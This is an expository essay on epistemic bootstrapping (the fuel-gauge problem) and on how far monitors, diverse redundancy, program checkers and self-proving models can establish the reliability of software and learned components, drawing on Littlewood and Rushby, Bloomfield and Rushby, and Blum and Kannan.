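Vogel called this bootstrapping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains why it is awkward for reliabilists. Roxanne reads the gauge accurately, the gauge is in fact reliable, and her deduction and induction are sound. If every step is reliable, reliabilism seems to imply that she is justified in concluding that the gauge is reliable. Yet she has never checked the gauge against anything else, and she would also have found no errors if it had been stuck on "full".

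Goldman's clause about other available processes does not rule out any of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank, because the gauge is accurate and so a dipstick would have confirmed each one.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, shows that the problem arises even without the step from ten days to a general conclusion. Suppose Roxanne knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. If she treats one reading as correct, she can conclude that the gauge is always right. For the original case, Barnett calculates that a gauge picking one of five possible readings at random would match the tank ten days in a row about once in ten million attempts. Anyone entitled to believe in ten matches could therefore hardly doubt that the gauge is reliable, so the mistake must come before the general conclusion is drawn.

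### Cohen's principle and its cost

In 2002 Stewart Cohen proposed that a source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. On this principle, Roxanne's gauge could not give her knowledge on the first day, because she does not yet know that it is reliable. Cohen argued that any theory without the principle, reliabilist or not, makes reliability too easy to know. In his example, a table looks red to me, so I believe that it is red. If it is red, it is not a white table under red lamps. I seem to have ruled out that possibility just by looking, although a white table under red lamps would have looked the same.

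The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Cohen's wording is too weak, because a person could satisfy it by using Roxanne's reasoning to acquire both pieces of knowledge together. To rule out that reasoning, the principle must require that knowledge of the source's reliability come first.

But then it is hard to see how knowledge could ever begin. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, illustrates this with thermometers. I may believe the first thermometer only if I already know it is reliable. I could check it against a second, but I may believe that one only after checking it against a third, and so on. Sooner or later I run out of thermometers, or return to one I have already used.

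Melchior argues that if Roxanne knows the tank is full but does not know the gauge is right, we must give up another plausible principle, closure. It says roughly that people know whatever they can see follows from what they know. Roxanne can see that if the tank is full and the gauge reads "full", the reading is correct. Melchior concludes that we must accept easy knowledge, give up closure, or become sceptics.

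Cohen (2010) tried to show that a person can establish the reliability of her colour vision without using it. Without looking at a card, she supposes that it looks red. Looking red is a good, though fallible, reason to think that something is red, so under this supposition she concludes that the card is red. Hence, if the card looks red, it is red. The same reasoning works for any card, so she seems to have established that her colour vision is reliable without looking at anything. Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, replies that the experience of a card's looking red itself justifies the belief that it is red, and a person who merely supposes that it looks red lacks that experience. To draw the inference anyway, she would already have to know that things that look red usually are red.

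Crispin Wright suggests instead that people are entitled to take basic sources such as perception for granted, because no inquiry could start otherwise. Critics answer that this makes it practical to trust perception but gives no reason to think that perception is reliable. The entitlement doesn't extend to Roxanne's gauge, for which Wright would require evidence. Ernest Sosa similarly holds that we may trust our senses by default but need a rational basis for trusting instruments. Melchior finds it hard to see what could justify treating the two differently. If Sosa is right, though, a passenger needs a rational basis for trusting a sign reader and its monitor, because both are instruments to the passenger, even if the monitor is built into the network.

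### A check that could not have failed

Titelbaum offers a different diagnosis, based on the idea, which he traces to Francis Bacon, that an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also have undermined it. Roxanne knows before she starts that she will count any gauge reading as a success.

He calls this a no-lose investigation and defines it by three conditions. Let p be the claim under investigation.

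- At the start, the person is not justified in believing p.
- She knows that at the end she will not be justified in believing that p is false.
- She knows that if p is true, she will be justified in believing it at the end.

He argues that a correct theory of justification should not allow such investigations, apart from a few special cases such as those involving memory loss. He gives the example of a king who has heard from an unreliable source that the jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and to invent convincing ones if he has not. Giacomo is a ladies' man, and all his stories are true. It would still be absurd for the king to consider the rumour confirmed, since he ordered favourable evidence and knew he would get it.

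Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it, because the process by which I know that I am conscious is surely reliable, even though it could never lead me to conclude that I am not. Titelbaum answers that anyone able to investigate whether she is conscious is already justified in believing that she is, so the first condition is not met.

A related test, which philosophers call sensitivity, is whether Roxanne would still believe the gauge was reliable if it were not. She would, so her belief fails the test, and Cohen notes that beliefs about the reliability of our own sources generally do. Melchior notes in *A Generality Problem for Bootstrapping and Sensitivity* that several critics reject sensitivity as a general requirement because some beliefs that fail it still seem to be knowledge.

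The test also detects random failures more easily than systematic ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Goldman's suggestion that if eyesight were unreliable, it would be unreliable at random. People would then form huge numbers of inconsistent beliefs and notice that something was wrong. If eyesight were systematically unreliable, the false beliefs would fit together and nobody would notice.

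### Asking a source about itself

Barnett compares Roxanne with Raymond, who visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes. Barnett calls this self-verification, by which he means only that a source vouches for its own reliability, not that it shows that an output is correct.

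Raymond's procedure can have an unfavourable result, since a fool would answer no half the time, whereas Roxanne's cannot. Barnett nevertheless thinks that both make the same basic mistake, which is to believe a source without prior reason to think it reliable. Roxanne makes it on the first day, as soon as she believes that the tank is full. In his view, using a source to assess itself adds no fault beyond that of trusting a questionable source at all. He limits this claim to justification and leaves open whether circular procedures have some further defect that prevents knowledge.

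For this account to work, Barnett has to say how much confidence a questionable source deserves. Suppose I think it equally likely that a source is always right and that it is right half the time. Its *expected reliability* is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. I should be that confident in its answer if I had no prior reason to favour either answer and the source doesn't lean towards one. Holding each of a hundred answers with 75% confidence makes me no more confident that the source is always right. I would become more confident of that only if I believed the individual answers more firmly than I should.

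People with good grounds for trusting a source can make the same mistake. In Barnett's example, Charles knows that his barometer is either 95% or 100% reliable and considers the two equally likely, so he should be 97.5% confident in each reading. If he treats a hundred readings as certain, he will count them all as correct and conclude that the barometer is 100% reliable, although he has learned nothing about its accuracy.

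A source's claim about its own reliability can be evidence, though often weak evidence. Carol meets a stranger who is equally likely to be a knight or a fool. A knight would certainly claim to be a knight, and a fool would do so half the time, so if the stranger claims to be a knight, she should be two-thirds confident that the claim is true. If the stranger instead said that someone else, also equally likely to be either, was a knight, she should be three-quarters confident. The difference arises because a fool who is wrong about himself always errs by claiming to be a knight, whereas his errors about others go both ways. Barnett regards this as a statistical complication that varies with the mix of sources, not as a sign of vicious circularity.

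Even this modest support disappears if the source might be systematically wrong. Suppose a source is equally likely to be right always, half the time or never, and it claims to be always right. A source that is always right or always wrong would make this claim, while one that guesses would make it only half the time. The claim therefore raises the probabilities of always right and always wrong from one-third to 40% each and lowers the probability of guessing from one-third to 20%. The source's expected reliability stays at 50%.

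### Defences of circular support

Some philosophers accept circular support. Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory strict enough to exclude bootstrapping leads to scepticism, and that scepticism is worse. William Alston held that if perception is in fact reliable, we can be justified in believing so by a record of its successes, even though we use perception to compile that record. But he admitted that one could say the same of gazing into a crystal ball, so such a record does not help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

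Peter Markie says Roxanne does gain evidence, and that her procedure seems defective only because she couldn't use it to answer someone who doubted the gauge. Cohen objects that the procedure should not convince Roxanne herself. Michael Bergmann thinks circular support is harmless when nobody doubts the source or ought to doubt it, and worthless otherwise. A regulator deciding whether to allow a sign reader on public roads ought to question it, so even on Bergmann's view the manufacturer could not rely on circular support in that case.

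Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reject a complete ban on bootstrapping and argue that fairly modest restrictions, drawn from the philosophy of science, are enough to answer the objection to reliabilism. Kallestrup finds recent defences of bootstrapped knowledge unsuccessful and argues that such arguments suffer from a more general form of circularity. These disputes matter less to engineers than to philosophers, because even the defenders of bootstrapping offer little help in choosing between a good instrument and a bad one.

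### What a consistency check adds

An engineer can easily repeat Roxanne's mistake. In the invented example of 1,000 road signs, the monitor passed 865 labels, of which 10 were wrong. A company that logged every passed label as correct would record 865 successes and no errors, however many of those labels were wrong.

Unlike Roxanne, the monitor can raise an alarm. It stayed silent for 90% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones, so its silence was 4.5 times as likely when the label was right and is therefore evidence for the label. But someone had to compare the labels with the signs to obtain those percentages.

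How much a consistency check can show depends on which failures would produce an inconsistency. Suppose Roxanne's car has two fuel dials. She thinks there is an 80% chance that both are accurate, a 15% chance that one gives random readings, and a 5% chance that both are wired to the same bent float and are wrong together. The dials then agree for ten days. With five possible readings, a random dial would match the other on all ten days about once in ten million tries, so she can almost rule that out. The dials would agree in either of the other two cases, so the ratio between those cases is still 16 to 1. Her confidence that the dials are accurate rises from 80% to about 94%, and another hundred days of agreement would leave it there.

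Comparing the dials was useful because random faults were her main worry. The remaining 6% is the chance of a shared failure, which further agreement between the dials cannot reduce. Monitors that compare a network's layers have the same limitation. Agreement between the layers is evidence against a fault that affects only some of them, but not against mud on the sign, which can mislead them all. Training on mislabelled signs could also lead the layers to agree on a wrong answer.

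### What makes a second check independent

Roxanne could have put a dipstick in the tank. Philosophers often say that she needed an independent check like this one, but Titelbaum complains that they rarely explain what "independent" means. He tentatively suggests that it partly means that the person checking could notice an unfavourable result. The dipstick meets this condition because, if the gauge were wrong, Roxanne would see that the fuel mark didn't match its reading.

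Independence must involve more than that, because she would also notice if two dials wired to the same float disagreed. The dipstick has the further advantage that a bent float or a loose wire does not change where fuel wets it, but this advantage depends on how she made the scale. If she marked "half" on the stick when the gauge read half, she copied the gauge's errors onto the stick. The stick's readings are then not independent of the gauge, even though the stick is a separate object that works in a different way.

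The same can happen with a map of speed limits. The map is a good check on the sign reader if its makers copied the limits from the road authority's records, but it may repeat the reader's errors if they collected the limits by driving with the same sign reader. Even a person who labels the recorded images afterwards might read a muddy 30 as 80. To catch that error, someone would have to consult the authority's records or go and look at the sign.

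A check can also be independent of one cause of error but not another. A bent float doesn't affect the dipstick, but parking on a slope may make both the stick and the gauge read wrong. For the same reason, Melchior notes that a person who tests one thermometer against another may still not know whether both are equally inaccurate.

Roxanne also needs a reason to trust the dipstick. On Barnett's account, she must have that reason before she relies on the stick, and it can't come from the gauge. She could pour measured cans of fuel into an empty tank and mark the stick after each one. A sceptic can ask how she knows the size of the cans, and Cohen's dilemma then arises again. But a bent float in the gauge cannot change the size of a can, so this test can reveal an error caused by the float.

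## Probability models of a component with a monitor

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If someone has measured how often a monitor stays silent on correct outputs and on incorrect ones, the rule gives the probability that an output is correct when no alarm sounds. It also gives the probability that an alarm marks a real error, which can be surprisingly low.

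### What silence and alarms are worth

Let a be the component's accuracy, d the monitor's detection rate and r its false alarm rate. A correct output passes with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability 1 − d. Correct outputs that pass therefore make up a share a(1 − r) of all outputs, and wrong ones that pass make up (1 − a)(1 − d), so

P(correct | no alarm) = a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − d)].

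SelfChecker, the image-classifier monitor, achieved d = 60.56% and r = 2.04% in laboratory tests. Suppose a monitor with these rates watches a component that is right 90% of the time. Of 10,000 outputs, 9,000 are correct, and the monitor passes about 8,816 of them. The other 1,000 are wrong, and it passes about 394 of those. So about 95.7% of the passed outputs are correct, compared with 90% without the monitor.

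Now suppose the component is right 99.9% of the time, so 100 of every 100,000 outputs are wrong. The monitor stops about 61 of these, but it also stops about 2,038 of the 99,900 correct ones, so only about 3% of its alarms mark a real error.

| Accuracy of the component | Passed outputs that are correct | Alarms that mark a real error | Outputs halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 76.7% | 7.9% |
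| 99% | 99.6% | 23.1% | 2.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.96% | 2.9% | 2.1% |

Silence multiplies the odds that an output is correct by (1 − r)/(1 − d), or about 2.5 here. For the 90% component, this raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 22 to 1. An alarm multiplies the odds of an error by d/r, or about 30, so it is much stronger evidence than silence. But at 99.9% accuracy, the odds of an error start at 1 to 999, so an error is still unlikely after an alarm. For half the alarms to be real at that accuracy, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2.04% to about 0.06%.

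When errors are rare, the residual error is roughly the component's own error rate multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − r), which is about 0.40 here. This monitor therefore cuts the error rate by about 60%, however good the component is. A hundredfold reduction would require a detection rate of about 99%.

The assumption that the two rates stay fixed across components is for illustration and is probably false. Suppose 600 of the first component's 1,000 errors involve blurred signs, which the monitor catches, and 400 involve muddy signs, which it misses. If engineers train the component to read blurred signs, its error rate falls from 10% to 4%, but the monitor's detection rate falls from 60% to zero. The residual error stays at about 4% because the monitor was already stopping the errors the engineers removed. Detection has also fallen in simulations as the monitored controller improved.

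### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn against estimating how often any two complex programs, such as a component and its monitor, fail together by testing them separately and multiplying their failure rates. If each program fails once in a thousand times, it does not follow that both will fail together only once in a million times. Experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task have shown that such programs cannot be assumed to fail independently.

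The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θA(x) be the probability that part A fails on input x, and θB(x) the same for part B. Even if the two fail independently on any given input, the joint failure rate is the average of θA(x)·θB(x) over all the inputs the system meets, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Littlewood and Miller expressed the difference in 1989 as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

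P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB).

Here pA and pB are the average failure rates of the two parts. Suppose half the inputs are easy and half are hard, and each part fails on 0.1% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each part then has an average failure rate of 5.05%, and multiplying the two averages gives a joint failure rate of 0.255%. The true joint rate is the average of 0.1% × 0.1% and 10% × 10%, or about 0.50%. The covariance is the difference, 0.245 percentage points.

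The covariance can also be negative. If part B instead failed on 10% of the easy inputs and 0.1% of the hard ones, its overall failure rate would still be 5.05%, but the joint failure rate would be only 0.01%. Separate tests of the two parts would give the same results in both cases, although one system lets through fifty times as many errors as the other. Two parts that each fail on 5.05% of inputs can have any joint failure rate from zero, if their failures never coincide, to 5.05%, if they always do.

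Designers therefore want a monitor that works well where the component works badly. To check this, they must know the covariance, which according to Littlewood and Rushby is typically unknown and hard to estimate. They can instead measure the monitor's detection rate on the component's actual errors. This rate reflects any dependence between the monitor's failures and the component's, but it applies only to that component and that mix of inputs.

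### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplication is allowed. Their work began with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and regulators required the system to fail at most one in a thousand times that the reactor needs shutting down. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, and either system can shut the reactor down alone. Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary system's software had no faults, but someone might claim that the secondary system had none, at least with high probability.

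Littlewood and Rushby call a part "perfect" if it will never fail, however long it operates. They count only critical failures, which violate the safety properties the system exists to protect. Perfection therefore differs from correctness, which means meeting a specification that may itself be wrong. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is good evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it.

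Let pA be the probability that the complex part A fails on a given input, and pB the probability that the simple part B is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same input.
2. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires that A fail and that B be imperfect.
3. An imperfect B might still catch some of A's failures, but the calculation cautiously assumes that it catches none.
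4. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect, which is pA × pB.

The fourth step is valid because imperfection is a property of B as a whole, and B either contains a flaw or doesn't before the input arrives. If pA and pB are known, A's failure on a hard input doesn't make B more likely to contain a flaw. It may well make B more likely to fail on the same input, which is why the ordinary failure rates of two complex parts cannot be multiplied.

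Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain this with two urns. One contains a ball for every situation the system could meet, and the balls for situations in which A fails are black. The other contains a ball for every program that comparable teams using the same methods might have written for B, and the balls for imperfect programs are black. Meeting a situation is like drawing a ball from the first urn, developing B is like drawing one from the second, and the two draws are independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 6 of 27 versions of a program never failed in extensive tests. If B were drawn from an urn with the same proportions, it would have about a 78% chance of being imperfect, or more if the tests missed some flaws.

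In the example with easy and hard inputs, suppose B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The joint failure rate is then at most 5.05% × 1%, or about 0.05%, even if any flaw in B affects exactly the inputs on which A fails.

### What the assessor does not know

The bound assumes that pA and pB are known, but an assessor can only estimate them, and the two estimates may depend on each other. If A fails in a test, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well.

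Multiplying average estimates can also give too low a figure. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements and that they didn't. If they did, A fails 0.1% of the time and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, the figures are 1% and 10%. The average estimates are 0.55% and 5.5%, whose product is 0.030%. The assessor should instead use the average of the two products, which is about 0.051%.

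Littlewood and Rushby argue that only causes common to both parts, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared mechanism, give an assessor good reason to link the two estimates. They therefore put all such causes into a separate probability C and cautiously assume that if one is present, the system certainly fails. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are now the assessor's average estimates, assuming no common cause. They consider 1 in 100,000 a plausible value for C, 1 in 1,000 for PA and 1 in 100 for PB. The result is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. If both PA and PB improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000. Once a monitor is good enough, the chance of a shared failure limits what anyone can claim for the system.

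A different method, by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, lets assessors state how confident they are in each limit without saying how the two beliefs are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, someone who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million.

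The remaining doubt can still greatly raise the average probability of failure. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 100,000 times and 95% confident that B has less than a 1% chance of being flawed. If the assessor says nothing more, the worst case is a 5% chance that A always fails and B is certainly flawed, so the average could be about 5%. If the assessor is also certain that A fails at most once in 1,000 times and that B has at most a 10% chance of being flawed, the worst-case average falls to about 5 in a million.

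A long run of successful tests is limited evidence that B is perfect, because B might instead fail extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues had found earlier that, in the worst case consistent with an assessor's limited prior beliefs, even endless successful tests would not raise confidence in perfection. They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability below some tiny threshold ε. The bound becomes ε(1 − pB) + pA·pB, where pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect.

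Supporting quasi-perfection through testing takes a very large number of successful tests. In an illustration loosely based on the Knight and Leveson experiment, Zhao and colleagues set ε at one in a million. Their upper limit on the probability that B is not quasi-perfect is 78% after one successful test, 76% after a thousand and 74% after a hundred thousand. It drops to about 0.014% after ten million.

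### Unneeded halts

At Sizewell B, the secondary system can shut the reactor down when the primary system doesn't. Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to the arrangement in which one part does all the work and a monitor can only raise an alarm. Each kind of monitor failure then has its own limit:

- missed failures per hour ≤ M₁ + FA × P₁
- unneeded halts per hour ≤ M₂ + F₂ × P₂

FA is the failure rate of the working part. P₁ is the probability that the monitor would ever miss a failure, and P₂ is the probability that it would ever raise a needless alarm. F₂ is the rate of needless alarms if the monitor is prone to them. M₁ and M₂ cover faults in anything the two parts share, such as a sensor. The total risk is the sum of each rate multiplied by the loss from that kind of failure.

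Even a modest claim about missed failures is useful, since a P₁ of 1 in 1,000 makes FA × P₁ a thousand times smaller than FA. Needless alarms require more care because only the monitor causes them, and it can do so at any time, not just when the working part fails. If a halt is expensive, P₂ may have to be as low as 1 in 1,000,000, unless tests show that F₂ is small.

Trying to avoid false alarms can also undermine a monitor. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty fuel computer had been generating the right pump commands but could not transmit them. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false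 alarms. It made the monitor's warning depend on a judgement about whether the computers it was supposed to check were working.

In May 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main instruments while the pilots were trying to recover.

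The A300's monitor did exactly what its designers specified, so it may have been perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. The fault was in the property it checked, because an implausible reading is an unreliable sign of a broken connection. Littlewood and Rushby say that how well a property indicates the intended event is a matter of reliability, not perfection, because it varies from one situation to the next. For the same reason, a program could perfectly detect disagreement between the layers of a neural network and still miss many of the network's errors.

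### Whether a learned monitor can meet the condition

The bound requires only an estimate of how often part A fails, so part A may be a neural network. The requirement on the monitor is much harder to meet. A monitor with a detection rate of 60.56% is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound reduces to pA. The bound then doesn't account for the benefit of the errors that the monitor catches, which someone has to measure on the component's own errors.

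A learned monitor that has never failed in testing still needs other grounds for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is only about 50%. Commercial aircraft require a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and a test to support that rate would have to last about 115,000 years. But if engineers understand the design well enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, they can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long as it was tested.

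Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for most learned components. In their June 2025 revision, they acknowledge progress in linking learned concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but say it still falls well short of what assurance requires. The 2026 proposal to monitor the internal features of a runway-landing network is a move in this direction.

They distinguish two kinds of monitored system. In an *assuredly guarded* system, the monitor uses no AI for perception or for choosing actions, so engineers can verify it by conventional means and it may qualify as possibly perfect. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, where an ordinary navigation system can check its position and an ordinary guidance system can take over if it strays. In an *unassuredly guarded* system, the monitor itself depends on AI. A self-driving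 car may have a carefully verified program for checking planned manoeuvres, but if that program relies on a neural network to locate pedestrians, its checks are only as reliable as the network.

The approach-cone monitor for landing aircraft could therefore qualify as possibly perfect, though only at detecting departures from the cone.

Some engineers hope to overcome this limitation by combining diverse networks, which have different architectures and training data. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such combinations are generally more reliable than their individual members, but they see no feasible way to show that the members fail independently and no strong reason to believe that they do. Some situations are hard for every network. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a self-driving taxi, and they doubt that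 any test set would have included such a case. However many difficult cases engineers collect, new ones seem to keep appearing. Combining diverse networks probably improves reliability, but nobody can say by how much in a particular system.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend giving learned monitors a supporting role. They describe a car whose main system identifies a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency system, built without AI, would detect only an obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. A learned safety system between the two could also treat the box as an unidentified obstacle, but early enough to change lanes. The safety argument depends on the emergency system, and the learned one makes the emergency system's crude interventions rarer. This arrangement works only if the emergency system covers all the hazards that matter, which is doubtful for driving,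 since forward collisions are only one of many kinds of accident.

### Combining the confidences of several monitors

Many monitors report a degree of confidence instead of a simple pass or alarm, and a system may have several of them. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, presents a method for combining their reports. The method starts from a mathematical proof that a vehicle with a neural-network controller will stay safe if certain assumptions hold, such as that the vehicle starts within a certain region and that particular equations describe how it moves. Each assumption has its own monitor, which estimates the probability that it holds, and the system combines these estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies.

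Each monitor has to be *calibrated*: when it reports 80%, its assumption should hold about 80% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues adjust each monitor using recorded cases where they know whether the assumption held. The adjustment is reliable only for similar cases, so a change in how often an assumption fails can make a calibrated monitor misleading, just as fog changes the residual error of a sign reader.

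If safety requires two assumptions to hold together, the simplest method is to multiply the two confidences, M₁ and M₂. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the average calibration error of the product. If the monitors' own calibration errors never exceed e₁ and e₂, the limit is

√(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂,

or 4e₁e₂ if that is larger. Var is the variance, which measures how widely a monitor's reports vary. If both errors are at most 5 percentage points and both variances are 0.04, the combined confidence can be off by about 14 points on average. The proof makes several simplifying assumptions, including that the two verification assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known.

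A second result limits overconfidence. If the product is x, neither M₁ nor M₂ can be below x, so the probability that both assumptions hold is at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂) when x exceeds both errors. For a combined confidence of 90%, this lower bound is about 72% if each monitor's error is at most 5 percentage points, and 81% if both monitors are perfectly calibrated. These guarantees are far weaker than the one-in-a-thousand figures used for possibly perfect monitors.

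A shared cause of failure can make the combined confidence too low or too high, depending on whether safety requires all the assumptions to hold or only one. Suppose two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together. If safety requires both, multiplying their probabilities gives 81%, but the true figure is 90%, so the estimate is cautious. If safety requires only one, as with two redundant sensors, assuming independence gives 99%, but the true figure is still 90%. The estimate is then too high because the second sensor adds no protection, just as a second fuel dial wired to the same float adds little evidence about the fuel level.

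Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underpowered car that had to climb a hill within 110 time steps, and on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, sometimes with a stuck fin. They scored how well each monitor distinguished safe from unsafe cases, with 0.5 being guessing and 1 being perfect. For the car, the individual monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and the product of their outputs scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, they scored 0.80 and 0.66, and the product scored 0.82. A method that learned from recorded data how the two monitors behave together scored 0.92 for the underwater vehicle, but slightly less than the product for the car.

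They also tried to make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. This worked for the underwater vehicle, where the product went from overstating the chance of safety by up to 18 percentage points to understating it at every level of confidence. For the car, the largest overstatement stayed at about 18 points. One of the monitors became more cautious on average but less cautious when it reported confidence of 90% or more, where overconfidence is most dangerous. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

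## What can and cannot be proved about checking an output

The probability models used a monitor's detection rate as an input, which someone had to measure on labelled outputs. For some tasks, mathematicians can prove a detection rate that holds for every wrong output, whatever caused the error. They have also proved that some kinds of monitor cannot exist, no matter how much data engineers collect.

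### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, define a program checker. Let f be a program that is meant to compute a function Ω, and suppose it has returned f(x) for the input x. The checker is a second program, which may use random numbers and may run f on other inputs. For every program f and every input x, it must meet two conditions:

- If f is correct on all inputs, the checker accepts f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ.
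- If f(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with probability at least 1 − δ.

The user can make δ as small as she likes by letting the checker run longer. If f(x) is right but f fails on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. Blum and Kannan also require the checker to be faster than any program that computes Ω, not counting the time f takes to answer. Otherwise a designer could recompute the answer with a second program, which might contain the same mistake.

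Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a well-known test of this kind for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. Let matrix A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty program returns a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The test doesn't multiply A by B. It picks a random column r of zeros and ones, and compares C times r with A times (B times r). If C is the right product, the two always agree. Here there are four possible choices of r:

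| r | A(Br) | Cr | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | agree |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | agree |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | differ |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | differ |

If C is wrong, at least half the choices of r expose the error, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose the wrong entry is in row i and column j. The possible columns r can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in their j-th number. Switching that number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between Cr and A(Br) in row i by exactly the size of the error, so the difference cannot be zero for both columns in a pair.

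Twenty independent rounds of the test miss a wrong product less than once in a million times and never reject a correct one. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method of multiplying takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the test take about 60 million. The guarantee requires that nobody can predict r. An attacker who knew the test would use only (1, 0) could return the wrong matrix above and pass.

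### Checkers that question the program itself

Some checkers get all their evidence from the program under test, f, so they are a form of self-monitoring. Blum and Kannan give one for programs that decide whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the names of the points. If f reports that the networks differ, the checker chooses one of them by a coin toss hidden from f, renames its points at random, and runs f to compare the result with the first network. It repeats this test several times. If the networks differ and f is correct, its outputs identify the chosen network every time. If the networks are the same, the renamed copies are indistinguishable, so f has only an even chance of identifying the choice each time, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so twenty times in a row. If f reports that the networks are the same, the checker uses further runs of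 f to build a matching of the points, then tests the matching directly.

The network checker can test f's answer because its own coin toss and renaming determine what that answer should be. Roxanne had no independent way to tell what her fuel gauge should read, so she could not learn anything about the gauge from the gauge alone.

Arithmetic structure can also help a user get correct answers from a faulty program. A program meant to multiply by 7 modulo a large prime might fail on an unknown 1% of inputs. To find 7x, a user can pick a random number r, run the program on x + r and on r, and subtract the second result from the first. Each of these inputs is uniformly random on its own, so both results are right at least 98% of the time, even if the program fails on x. Repeating this several times with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

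The same example shows that consistency establishes little without outside knowledge. A program that multiplies everything by 8 passes every comparison of this type, because its answers also add and subtract correctly. Knowing that 7 times 1 is 7 is enough to show that the program is wrong. Road signs have no comparable rule connecting the right label for one image with the right labels for randomly chosen others. A monitor that makes small changes to an image and expects the same label relies on a rule that usually holds, but not always.

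### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a learned component to output a proof along with its answer. The work appeared at a conference in 2025 under the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

The model sends its proof to a verifier, a fairly simple program that a person writes for the task. The verifier may query the model several times before it accepts or rejects the answer. It must be *complete*, meaning that some prover can make it accept every correct answer, and *sound*, meaning that no prover, however powerful, can make it accept a wrong answer with probability above some small number s. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β on inputs from a given distribution. Such a model answers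 correctly with probability at least β − s on inputs from that distribution.

*Self-Proving Models* tests the idea on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6. In the paper's code, the proof is a pair of whole numbers called Bézout coefficients, such as 3 and −2, for which 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum equals 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 6. A model that answered 3 could not supply a proof, because every sum of multiples of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6. In this task, s, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, is therefore zero.

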